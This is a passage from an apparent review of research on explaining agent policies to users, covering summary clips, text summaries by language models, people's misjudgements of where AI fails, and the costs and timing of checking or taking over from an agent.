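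The choice of clips made a more consistent difference when participants had to work out what each agent was trying to do. Participants selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to its strategy, gaining points for correct choices and losing points for wrong ones. People who saw important states scored 2.5 without maps and 2.55 with them, while those who saw likely states scored 1.5 without maps and 0.73 with them. The maps did not significantly improve these scores. They may have improved participants' written descriptions of the agents' strategies, mostly because more people noticed that the agents paid attention to Pac-Man's immediate surroundings, but this evidence is also weak (p = 0.088).

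Most participants didn't mention using the maps, which partly explains why the maps helped so little. Some found the highlighting hard to follow in a moving video, and others misread it. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention ranged over the whole screen, when it had not yet learned what to look at. The 19 participants who had taken a course in AI or done research on it seemed to get more from the maps when comparing agents, but each group had only four or five of them, so this is weak evidence.

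Huber and colleagues describe the choice between agents as a measure of well-calibrated trust, but a participant can choose the better agent while greatly overestimating both.

### How two separate summaries can hide the difference

Clips of important states work less well for comparing two agents that are both fairly good. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) points out that two such agents may rank the same states as most important and take the same action in them. Two self-driving cars might both brake for a pedestrian and both take the right exit. Their summaries would look alike even if one car drove much too close to others the rest of the time. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer can't see how both cars would handle the same one.

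Amitai and Amir's solution, an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS, looks for states in which the two agents would act differently. One agent, the Leader, plays the game. In every state, the algorithm checks what the other agent, the Disagreer, would do. If the two actions differ, it lets the Disagreer continue for a few steps and records the result. It then returns to the state where their actions differed, and the Leader continues from there. Afterwards the two agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which parts of the game they reach.

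Most disagreements don't matter, as when two cars overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. The algorithm therefore ranks disagreements by how much better one agent's final position is than the other's. It puts both agents' action values on a common scale and adds their valuations of each position, so a disagreement ranks highly when both agents give one final position a high value and the other a low value. The user sees the top five disagreements, with both agents on the screen together.

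The first experiment used Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points. A second, which was worse at perceiving oncoming cars, averaged 55,000, and a third, with half as much training, averaged 50,000. Seventy-four people from Mechanical Turk saw either disagreements between agents or a separate summary of important states for each agent. In all three comparisons, those who saw disagreements were significantly more likely to choose the better agent.

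People who saw separate summaries struggled to tell which agent was better, even when one scored twice as high as the other. Their comments suggest they thought the best agent was indecisive. Amitai and Amir attribute this to one of the five clips, in which the frog leaps between logs as if undecided. That clip may have outweighed a large difference in skill.

The experiment probably makes the choice of states look more important than it is. The disagreement clips showed both agents on the same screen in the same situation, while the other group had to compare two separate videos, so some or all of the improvement might come from showing the agents together. The agents' scores were also averages of only ten games, which makes it less certain that the 55,000-point agent really was better than the 50,000-point one.

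In a second experiment, 45 people compared cars on a simulated motorway. The cars had different priorities, so none was best overall. One was rewarded for keeping its distance from nearby vehicles, another for driving fast in the right-hand lane, and a third for driving fast with a clear lane ahead. Participants had to say which of two cars showed a particular trait more strongly.

Disagreement clips helped significantly for one pair of cars, but mostly because the other method's clips of the distance-keeping car all happened to show it in the right-hand lane, so it looked as if it preferred that lane. For the other pair, the disagreement clips may have misled people. They showed the clear-lane car with no traffic ahead, so it drove fast and seemed less concerned about keeping its distance.

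The disagreement clips did not significantly change participants' confidence or satisfaction in either experiment. The Frogger players chose much better with one kind of summary than with the other, but asking them how confident or satisfied they were would not have shown this.

### Summaries in words

Someone watching a video has to work out what the agent is doing. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to work this out and describe it in writing. Its system, SySLLM, turns each observation and action into a sentence, for example that the agent is facing a locked door. It collects these sentences over many complete runs, usually 50, and prompts GPT-4 Turbo to describe the agent's general behaviour. If the record is too long for the model to read at once, SySLLM summarises it in parts and then summarises those summaries. It produces several candidate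 texts and picks one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual, to balance general and specific statements.

Six graduate students who research reinforcement learning checked SySLLM's texts. They watched two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. The texts covered 84% of the points the students made, and the students agreed with 84% of the points in the texts, with partial matches counting as half. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the model made up very little. But the students had seen only a small part of each agent's behaviour, so they may have rejected some true statements or accepted false ones that seemed plausible.

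The user study compared these texts with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Its 192 participants, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, judged three agents in a grid world where the task was to find a key and unlock a door. One agent could see 7 × 7 cells and succeeded in 93% of runs, another could see only 3 × 3 cells and succeeded in 77%, and the third acted at random and never succeeded. Participants watched a two-minute video of one of the first two agents, then read the text and watched the clips. They rated the text higher than the clips on all eight measures of explanation quality, and 75.5% said it was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

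Participants then had to match each summary to an agent by choosing one of three 20-second videos. Some saw only texts and the others only clips, and both groups did better than guessing. The paper's introduction says that people performed "equally well or better" with text, but the results show no significant difference for any of the three agents. An earlier version, *From Actions to Words* (2025), also reports the sizes of the differences, which did not all favour the same format. One format could still be better, because with about 96 people in each group the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

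Text made people significantly more confident, but not significantly more accurate, when matching the short-sighted agent. People may have liked the text partly because it offered reasons. One participant said that the agent seemed to turn at random corners in the video and that the text explained why. But the language model was given only a record of observations, actions and rewards, so it had to infer why the agent turned. A wrong explanation could have been just as satisfying to read.

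The study also did not ask participants which agent was better. Text could suit that question well because it can include averages, which no single clip can show. SySLLM's text about the agent with the wider view correctly states that it usually finishes in 15 to 25 steps. But one of the points that Admoni and colleagues list from the text about the short-sighted agent is that it finds keys and doors "efficiently". That agent failed in almost a quarter of its runs and took more than twice as many steps on average. Someone who read only the listed points would have little reason to suspect how much worse it was.

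A summary of a team has to show how its agents work together. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied teams in which every robot has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. Such a team can complete its tasks in a different order from one run to the next. Their method works out which tasks had to come before others and which robots did each task. Users see a table of which robots do each task, a list of ordering rules, and the three most common plans from 100 runs, with how often each occurred.

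Twenty people, recruited through university mailing lists, used this summary and a simpler one that gave each robot its own flowchart. They answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the team summary and 3.1 with the flowcharts. The questions covered which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. The flowcharts could mislead people about the team because the most likely sequence for each robot may not combine into the most likely plan for the whole team.

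Only one of seven ratings, for completeness, was significantly higher for the team summary. Participants gave these ratings after the researchers told them how many questions they had answered correctly, so not knowing their scores doesn't explain this result. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the familiar layout of a flowchart. With so few participants, the study could also have missed modest differences in opinion. In a separate experiment with 21 people, the researchers tested answers to users' questions about a team, such as why certain robots do not complete a task. Accuracy and all seven ratings improved in that experiment.

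### Important moments are not a representative sample

A summary that selects important states shows them far more often than they occur. For example, the coding agent succeeds on 95.2% of steps overall but on only 70% of database migrations. If a tool shows the user five of the agent's most consequential steps, and all five are migrations, the user will see 3.5 successes on average. A user who treats these clips as typical may conclude that the agent succeeds only about 70% of the time. The same assumption would lead them to overestimate an agent that handled dangerous moments well but was careless about everything else.

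The same clips of migrations would also make the second coding agent look better than the first, even though the second fails more often overall. It is better than the first at migrations (90%) but worse at routine steps (94%).

Whether the user would be wrong to choose the second agent depends on how much harm each failure does. If a failed migration is c times as harmful as a failed routine step, the expected harm over 1,000 steps, 100 of them migrations, is:

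First agent: 18 + 30c

Second agent: 54 + 10c

The two are equal when c = 1.8. If a failed migration does at least twice as much harm as a failed routine step, the second agent is better, as the clips suggest. A summary that concentrates on important states is therefore useful for avoiding the most harmful mistakes, but not for judging how often an agent fails.

Five clips are also a small sample. If the tool picked five migrations at random for each agent, the second agent would have more successes only about two times in three. Otherwise the agents would tie or the first would look better.

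Some participants seemed to read a lot into single events. In the second Pac-Man experiment, one participant preferred the 400-game agent because a ghost had caught the 200-game agent at least once. That choice was correct, but similar reasoning about the hesitant frog led people to choose the wrong agent. Amir and Amir argue that summaries should include how likely each situation is, so that viewers don't give it too much or too little weight. Their experiments did not test this, and participants had to choose between agents, not estimate how many points each would score.

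An agent's mistaken beliefs can also distort the selection. If the Frogger agent with poor vision fails to notice a car, it may rate hopping into the road about the same as waiting. The state then counts as unimportant, so the summary may leave out the kind of accident that users most need to know about. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may not recognise the states that people would consider important. Other researchers select clips to reveal an agent's weaknesses or to teach users when to take over.

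These methods would need changes to work on a coding agent. An agent built on a language model does not normally calculate a value for each possible action, so a designer would need another way to decide which steps are important, such as by how hard they are to undo. Amir and Amir also doubted that video clips would suit software such as a personal assistant, which has no body to watch.

A designer could keep the selected examples and add the missing frequencies, as Boggess and colleagues did when they showed how often each team plan occurred. For the coding agent, the summary would list each kind of step with its success rate and share of the work. The user could then watch a migration go wrong without concluding that the agent fails 30% of the time, and could recalculate the average success rate for a different mix of work.

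## Do users who have watched an agent know where it fails?

Someone can pick the better of two agents without knowing what either does badly. To learn an agent's limitations, a user has to infer how it will do in situations they haven't seen from those they have. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, built agents with known faults to test whether people can do this.

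### Three Frogger agents with built-in faults

Their three agents played Frogger and could see only what was near the frog in each of four directions. The researchers tuned the first agent's range of vision to get the best results. The second agent could see cars from much further away, which made it so cautious that it often ran out of the 100 moves allowed for a level. The third had the same vision as the first but lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, twice what it earned for getting a frog across. It learned never to enter the river, and usually lost its lives to cars after reaching the grass between the road and the water.

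Over 2,000 test games, the agents lost lives in very different ways:

| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost to the move limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tuned | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| Far-sighted | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Water-avoiding | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

Sequeira and Gervasio made short videos of each agent, as in HIGHLIGHTS, but chose the clips in eleven ways. Six used a single kind of moment:

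- *Maxima* are moments that the agent values at least as highly as anything that could come next, and *minima* are moments that it values no more highly than anything that could come next.
- In *certain* moments the agent nearly always took the same action, and in *uncertain* ones it spread its choices over several. The counts included training games, so these could be moments that the agent had found hard to learn.
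- *Frequent* and *infrequent* moments are those it met most and least often.

Three more videos were each half one kind of clip and half its opposite, and one had a clip of each of the six kinds. The last was a single longer sequence that ran from a minimum to a maximum. Most videos had four clips of about five seconds each.

The researchers recruited 82 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of the eleven kinds of video, with the three agents side by side. They marked where in the game each agent spent most of its time and where it needed more practice. They also rated, from 1 to 5, whether each agent could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help to improve. The researchers called the agents "players" in the instructions so that participants would think the agents were human.

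### Which clips misled people about which agent

Sequeira and Gervasio compared the answers with the agents' records using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 (the same pattern) to 1 (as different as possible). The first three columns of the table below cover where each agent needed practice, and the last two cover how the three agents compared with one another.

| Clips | Practice: well-tuned | Practice: far-sighted | Practice: water-avoiding | Levels they could reach | Help they needed |
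|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
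| Frequent and infrequent | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Sequence | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The same kind of clip could reveal one agent's weakness and hide another's. Clips of maxima and moments of certainty showed people accurately where the well-tuned agent needed practice, but misled them about the far-sighted one. Clips of minima were accurate about the far-sighted agent, but misled people about where the well-tuned agent needed practice and made them underrate it. The mixture of frequent and infrequent moments worked well for both agents.

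The figures for the water-avoiding agent are harder to interpret because the answer key counted deaths in each part of the game but not lives lost to the move limit. This agent never entered the river, so it never died there. A participant who said it needed practice on the river would have been marked wrong, even though Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that jumping onto the logs was its main difficulty. Participants tended to think it needed practice everywhere. The key also omits most of the far-sighted agent's lost lives.

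The video with one clip of each kind gave poor results overall, and people were least confident after watching it. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the variety confused them. Half of the clips in the video also showed rare or uncertain moments, which may have made the agents look worse than they were.

Each kind of video received only about 42 sets of answers, and the study reports no margins of error for these divergences. Each video also had so few clips that some differences may come from the particular clips chosen. The evidence that one-sided selections can mislead people is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact ranking of the eleven kinds of video.

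### Two ways to fill in the gaps

What people learn from a set of clips also depends on how they reason from them. They might work out the agent's goal and expect it to do whatever best serves that goal, or they might look for the most similar situation they have seen and expect the same action again. Researchers model the first as *inverse reinforcement learning* and the second as *imitation learning*.

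In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues built summaries for each procedure and first tested them on programs that stood in for users. In a grid world, a small Pac-Man game and a simulator of HIV treatment, a program generally predicted the agent's actions best from a summary designed for the procedure it used.

They then showed 147 people from Mechanical Turk one summary each and asked them to predict nine further actions. In the HIV simulator, the agent used six blood measurements to choose between four combinations of two drugs. The researchers disguised the names of the disease and the drugs so that people could not use what they already knew. One summary had 12 separate cases, selected for people who match similar situations. The other had three-step sequences, selected for people who infer goals.

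When asked how they made their predictions, 78% of the people in the HIV task described matching similar cases, and only one person described inferring a goal. Those who saw the summary designed for matching predicted 45% of the actions correctly, compared with 33% for those who saw the other summary and 25% for guessing.

In the grid world, the agent moved according to the colours of the tiles. People got 38% right with one summary and 37% with the other, against 20% for guessing. Accuracy varied more with how people described their reasoning. The 27% who described inferring a goal got 66% right, while the 15% who described matching got 27% right. This comparison involves only 31 people, and those who worked out the goal may have thought harder about the task.

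Lage and colleagues chose summaries and test cases on which the two procedures would give different results, so the benefit of a matched summary may be smaller with ordinary clips. People also used features that the agent ignored. Some thought it was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it responded only to colour. Someone who makes that mistake could watch many more clips and still predict the wrong action whenever colour and position imply different ones.

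### Failures that follow a rule

Some agents' failures are easier to learn than others'. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied people who take advice from an AI and have to know when to overrule it. They call the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong its *error boundary*. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) quotes their formal definition, a function f that marks the model's output h(x) for each input x as correct or incorrect:

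f: (x, h(x)) → {T, F}

Bansal and colleagues found that people learn this boundary better when it is *parsimonious*, meaning that a short rule describes it, and when it is not *stochastic*, so that the same kind of case always gives the same result. People also learn it better when the task has few *dimensions*, or features that could matter. Better knowledge of the boundary improved the joint performance of person and AI.

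Knowing an agent's limitations is much more useful when its failures follow a pattern than when they are random. Suppose the coding agent from earlier, which fails on 30 of every 100 migrations, fails on exactly the 30 that involve the largest tables. A user who learns this rule can check those 30 and catch every failure. If the agent fails just as often but at random, checking 30 migrations will catch only nine failures on average, and the user has to check all 100 to be sure of catching every one.

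The random pattern is also harder to discover. Someone who watches five migrations has about a 17% chance of seeing no failure (0.7⁵), and someone who does see one can't tell which feature of the migration caused it. The cause is even harder to identify when tasks have more features. If failures depend on a combination of two features, the number of possible pairs rises from 10 in a task with five features to 190 in a task with 20.

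People can miss even a pattern of errors that depends on one feature if the pattern is only a tendency. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people judged whether videos showed stalled or flowing blood vessels, with advice from an AI classifier. One version of the classifier made both kinds of error about equally often, and two versions made one kind more often than the other. Of the 33 people who used one of those two versions, 21 thought it made both kinds equally often. Across all versions, 72% of users disagreed or were unsure when asked whether they knew what types of error the classifier made.

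Both studies concern AI that gives single judgements. An agent's errors may be harder to learn because the cause of a failure can be many steps earlier. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies have compared different patterns of AI error.

### From one answer to the next

Users of language models face an extreme version of this problem, because the same model can attempt almost anything. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to judge how it will do on another. Participants recruited through Prolific estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 examples of these judgments, with questions from 79 tasks, including law,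 chemistry and logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs, people did not change their estimate. For example, seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy did not change how well they expected it to do arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used it to choose later questions. Its predictions were fairly accurate, which suggests that people generalise in similar ways to one another.

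This model predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. The difficulty of the questions also seemed to matter. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour had little effect on people's expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer made them more likely to revise those expectations.

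Reasonable inferences of this kind can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user might correctly give the first model only arithmetic problems but assume the second can do all three kinds. If the user has equal numbers of each, the first model solves every problem it is given and the second solves two thirds.

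To see whether this happens with real models, they compared eight models' answers with people's predicted expectations. If b is a person's belief that the model will be right, and y is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score for each question is:

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The weight α sets how much mistakes matter. When α was 1, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 after scaling. When α was 99, as for a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, it had the worst, 0.379. The paper concludes that larger models can give people false confidence, but the best model at that setting, the much smaller Alpaca, scored only 0.392. With so much weight on mistakes, each score is close to people's average doubt about the questions that model got wrong, so this doubt differed by only about one percentage point between the best and worst models. The results better support the finding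 that people were far too confident in every model on the questions it got wrong.

### Does AI find hard what people find hard?

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest that such mistakes can come from what they call *human projection*. People judge one another on the assumption that some tasks are harder than others for everyone, and they apply the same assumption to AI.

This assumption makes sense for people, because a failure is more informative when the question is easy, and a success when it is hard. Suppose a strong student gets 98% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80% and 30%. If an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a student is strong, that estimate should fall to 9% after the student fails an easy question, but only to 22% after a hard one. It should rise to 73% after the student gets a hard question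 right, but only to 55% after an easy one.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school mathematics questions, measuring each question's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% of the questions correctly and failed about a fifth at every level of difficulty. Its failure on an easy question was therefore no more informative about its ability than a failure on a hard one.

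The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's answers gave it about a 90% chance of being right on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. Another 222 people, who predicted a random person's answers, gave 85% and 30%. So people expected difficulty to lower ChatGPT's accuracy about half as much as a person's, but it actually had no effect on ChatGPT's accuracy.

In a second stage, participants saw one of ChatGPT's answers and revised their prediction of how it would do on another question. Their estimate rose more after a correct answer to a hard question than after a correct answer to an easy one. For a hard and an easy question 80 points apart in difficulty, the difference was about 13 percentage points. Their estimate fell more after a wrong answer to an easy question than after a wrong answer to a hard one, but the same gap in difficulty made a difference of only about six points.

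Users who judge an AI's general ability from one kind of task tend to use it for everything or for nothing. If it beats people at that task, they infer that it must beat people at the rest. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with an AI that solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. Participants assigned 60 problems to the AI or to people, saw each result, and then chose who would do ten more of each kind. The best choice was people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

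Dreyfuss and Raux also varied how human the AI seemed. Of the 59 people who saw it presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, 34% gave it all the work and 55% made the best choice. Of the 58 who saw it presented as a "black box", 15% gave it all the work and 73% made the best choice. In an earlier sample of 309 people, those who saw the black box were also less likely than those who saw Morgan to give it all the work, but they were no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think people in the earlier sample misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they labelled the problems more clearly in the later one.

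Projection is probably not the only reason people delegated too much to the AI. Someone who split the 30 easy problems equally between the AI and people would, by luck, see the AI do at least as well as people about 30% of the time. The mistake also lowered the expected score by only 1.2 correct answers out of 20. But luck doesn't explain why people chose differently under the two presentations.

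People also react to how strange an error looks. In a field experiment by the same researchers, 905 current or expecting parents saw a parenting chatbot give useless answers to real questions. Someone who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or a less human mistake, such as a discussion of baby food. Errors that looked less reasonable reduced people's belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than errors that looked more reasonable, although the chatbot was highly accurate overall. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw the stranger errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others.

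Human difficulty is a better guide to some newer agents than to ChatGPT 3.5, an old model that answered single questions. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on long tasks. Of the tasks that would take a skilled person over two hours, 76.3% were hard for the agents, compared with 57.4% of those that would take between half an hour and two hours and 44.4% of shorter ones. People are right to expect these agents to struggle more with harder tasks, but would be wrong to assume that a task is safe to delegate because it is easy for a person. For example, an agent that works from occasional screenshots can't reliably close a moving pop-up. Benchmark designers look for tasks that challenge agents, though, so easy tasks may cause trouble less often in everyday use.

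### Right on average, wrong about where

The people who predicted whether ChatGPT would answer mathematics questions correctly gave it an average chance of 80%, and it got 82% right. Their average was close because they overestimated ChatGPT on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones, and the two errors cancelled out.

In Sequeira and Gervasio's study, participants who watched videos of frequent moments judged almost exactly how the three agents compared in the levels they could reach (0.00), but badly misjudged how much help each one needed (0.73). Videos of typical moments can show how well an agent usually plays without showing what goes wrong when it loses.

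To know where an agent fails, a user has to connect its failures with the right feature of the situation, such as the river in Frogger. People connected ChatGPT's failures with question difficulty, which was the wrong feature. If someone could check only 41 of its 414 answers and chose those to the hardest questions, they would find about eight mistakes, roughly as many as if they had chosen at random.

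## When should a user take over, and can that be taught?

A user should intervene when the expected benefit outweighs the downsides, including the user's time and any damage the user does by interfering. The benefit depends on how likely the agent is to fail in that situation, how much harm the failure would do, and how much of that harm the user would prevent. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to when to intervene, though it is often the only figure a user has.

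### Which coding steps are worth checking?

Suppose the coding agent takes 100 steps, of which 90 are routine and ten are database migrations. On average, 1.8 of the routine steps and three of the migrations will fail. If each failure costs 100 units, each check costs 5, and a check catches 90% of failures before they do harm, the user can expect these costs:

| What the user checks | Cost of checks | Cost of failures | Total |
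|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 480 | 480 |
| Everything | 500 | 48 | 548 |
| Only the migrations | 50 | 210 | 260 |

Checking everything leaves the user worse off than checking nothing, because a check on a routine step saves only 1.8 units on average, while a check on a migration saves 27.

User B, who knows that the failures are concentrated in migrations, can work this out. User A knows only that the agent succeeds on 95.2% of steps, so A expects any check to save 0.048 × 0.9 × 100 = 4.3 units. A check takes 5 units, so A never checks. A's estimate of the agent's success rate and A's arithmetic are both correct, but A still ends up 220 units worse off than B.

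In general, a check is worth making when

p × d × L > k

where p is the chance that the step fails, d is the share of failures that a check catches, L is the cost of a failure and k is the cost of a check. Changing only L gives these totals:

| Cost of a failure | Check nothing | Check everything | Check only migrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 505 | 71 |
| 100 | 480 | 548 | 260 |
| 200 | 960 | 596 | 470 |
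| 300 | 1,440 | 644 | 680 |

B should check nothing if a failure would mean a loss of less than about 19 units, and everything if the loss would be more than about 278. A switches straight from checking nothing to checking everything at about 116. Below 19 and above 278, A and B therefore do the same thing, and B's extra knowledge saves nothing. At 200 units, A wastes time checking routine steps and loses 126 units more than B.

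These figures leave out false alarms, in which the user stops a sound step. They also treat a failed migration as no more harmful than a failed routine step. If it is more harmful, B has even more reason to check migrations.

### Taking over for several steps

Checking a step leaves the agent in charge, but a user can also take over for a while, as when a driver takes the wheel from a self-driving car. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) models this kind of takeover. At every step, the human sees the current state and can take over for h steps at a cost of c. Both policies are fixed, so neither the human nor the agent gets better or worse with experience.

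Menkes and colleagues point out that an optimal rule for taking over exists, but they do not derive it. Standard methods give its form. If V(s) is the most reward that human and agent can expect to collect between them from state s onwards, then, leaving out any discount on later rewards:

V(s) = max { E_agent[r₁ + V(s₁)], E_human[r₁ + … + r_h + V(s_h)] − c }

Here r₁ is the reward from the next step and s₁ is the state it leads to. The human should take over when the expression containing c is larger. The other expression covers only one step by the agent, because the human can wait and decide again at the next state. Waiting is better as long as it does no harm, for instance while the agent is still doing routine work. In practice, users cannot do this calculation because they do not know the agent's policy.

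The length of a takeover also matters. Suppose a programmer would fail on 5% of steps of either kind. Taking over for a single migration reduces expected harm by 25 units, from 30 to 5. But if taking over commits them to ten steps, one migration and nine routine ones, they add 27 units of expected harm on the routine steps, because the agent fails on only 2% of those. The takeover then results in 2 units more expected harm than leaving the agent in control, before counting c.

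### When an early mistake spoils later steps

In the coding example, each failure does its harm separately, but in many tasks an early mistake also ruins the steps that follow. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out when an agent should pause and ask for a check in such tasks. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents that booked travel, edited images and did other everyday jobs. People who saw a wrong result usually went back to the start, looked for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

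Their model adds up the expected time for each of these activities and chooses the checkpoints that minimize the total. A check takes time, but if it reveals a mistake, the user searches only the steps since the last check. In one simulated task of 16 steps, the agent had a 75% chance of success on each of four steps in the middle and a 90% or 95% chance on each of the others. The model placed checks closest together among those four middle steps. When every step had the same success rate, it placed a check after nearly every step at rates of 70% or below, and a single check at the end at 99%.

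Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the scheduled checks cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%). They reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early in the task, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the scheduled checks.

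The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Every task in the comparison contained a mistake, but at the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would contain none, and extra checks on those would only take up time. The researchers also assumed that users recognise every mistake they look at, but the eight participants in the earlier study failed to identify a mistake in five of 40 trials. Their model counts only time, so a deleted file counts the same as any other step that the agent has to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that high-stakes actions might need a mandatory check however reliable the agent is.

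With a schedule like this, users don't have to know where the agent fails, but the schedule's designer needs a success rate for each kind of step. A designer who had only the 95.2% average would spread the coding agent's checks without regard to migrations.

### Showing people what an agent considers critical

Users can also learn to decide for themselves. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed teaching them with examples of *critical states*, their term for important states. They define these in two ways. In one, a state is critical if the agent strongly prefers a few actions there, so that its choices have low *entropy*, a measure of how spread out they are:

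H(π(·|s)) < t

In the other, a state is critical if the best action is much better than the average action:

max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

In both formulas, t is a threshold that the designer sets. The entropy definition works only if the agent acts randomly when its choice does not matter, so Huang and colleagues trained their agents with a method that rewards such randomness. They found the second definition more reliable in practice. It uses the average action where the HIGHLIGHTS formula uses the worst, so a state with many good actions and one disastrous action scores lower.

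The user is supposed to compare the agent's critical states with their own. For example, a passenger may have seen that a self-driving car's critical states include red lights and pedestrians on a crossing, and that it stops correctly for both. The passenger can then leave the car alone in those situations. But if someone crosses the road elsewhere, which none of the examples showed, the passenger should take over, because the car may not treat the situation as critical. This requires the passenger to know the task well and to infer from a few examples what else the car would treat as critical.

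Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to errors in such examples. They recruited 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them among six conditions, or about 12 people in each. The task was Pong, a game in which each player moves a paddle to hit a ball past the opponent. Five groups saw a set of critical states that the researchers had put together by hand:

- a correct set
- a set with a critical state missing
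- a set that included a state that was not critical
- a set with a milder version of that error
- a set in which the agent took the wrong action in a critical state

The sixth group saw no examples and learned only that the agent wins 95% of its games. Participants then rated how much they trusted the agent, whether they would deploy it, and whether it needed their help. They also looked at six still scenes from the game, two of them critical, and said whether they would take control in each.

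Only the wrong action clearly reduced trust, although Huang and colleagues had expected all the errors to do so. It lowered participants' opinion of the agent on all three questions (p < 0.0001). Missing or unnecessary critical states had no significant effect on the ratings. The researchers suggest that people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple.

They also expected people to take over in critical states where the examples suggested that the agent would go wrong. The results only partly supported this. People who had seen the wrong action were significantly more likely to take over than those who had seen the correct set in just one of the two critical scenes (p = 0.05) and in one weakly critical scene (p < 0.01). People who had seen missing or unnecessary critical states also tended to take over more often, but this difference could easily be due to chance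 (p = 0.11).

Almost half of the people who saw the correct set still chose to take over in the critical scenes, although they had watched the agent do the right thing in similar ones. Huang and colleagues count these takeovers as unnecessary. But the question included no penalty for taking over, and when c is zero, a user should take over whenever they expect to play even slightly better than the agent. The answers therefore don't show whether these people misunderstood the agent or saw no reason to leave it in control.

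### Two cars with similar crash rates

A second experiment used two agents that had learned to steer on a simulated motorway. One had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed once every 700 time steps on average. The other had trained for 3,000 rounds and crashed once every 640, but it failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better agent could handle. Huang and colleagues recruited another 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person saw both agents drive, either in ten critical states, in randomly chosen states, or for one continuous minute. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine still scenes, seven of them critical.

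Of the three groups, only people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse car than from the better one (p = 0.001). Trust ratings were also higher for the better car, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This is better evidence than the Pong study, because the examples came from trained agents rather than from sets the researchers had designed to contain errors. But the significant result combines all seven critical scenes, so it shows only that people were warier of the worse car in general. They may still not have known where it fails. People who had seen critical states were also less inclined to take over from either car than the other groups were. This is an improvement in scenes the car can handle, but it is dangerous in the rest, which for the worse car included at least two of the seven.

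### A car that drives badly in one lane

Menkes and colleagues tested more directly whether people can learn where to take over. Their aim was to choose the clips that would best prepare a human for this decision. They proposed three ways to score a possible set of clips, each of which treats a computer program as a stand-in for the viewer:

- *Uncertainty*: Several neural networks learn to estimate the agent's action values from the clips alone. The score measures how much they disagree with one another, relative to networks that learned from all the recordings. Lower is better.
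- *Value error*: This score is the squared difference between the average estimate of the networks that learned from the clips and that of the networks that learned from everything. Lower is better.
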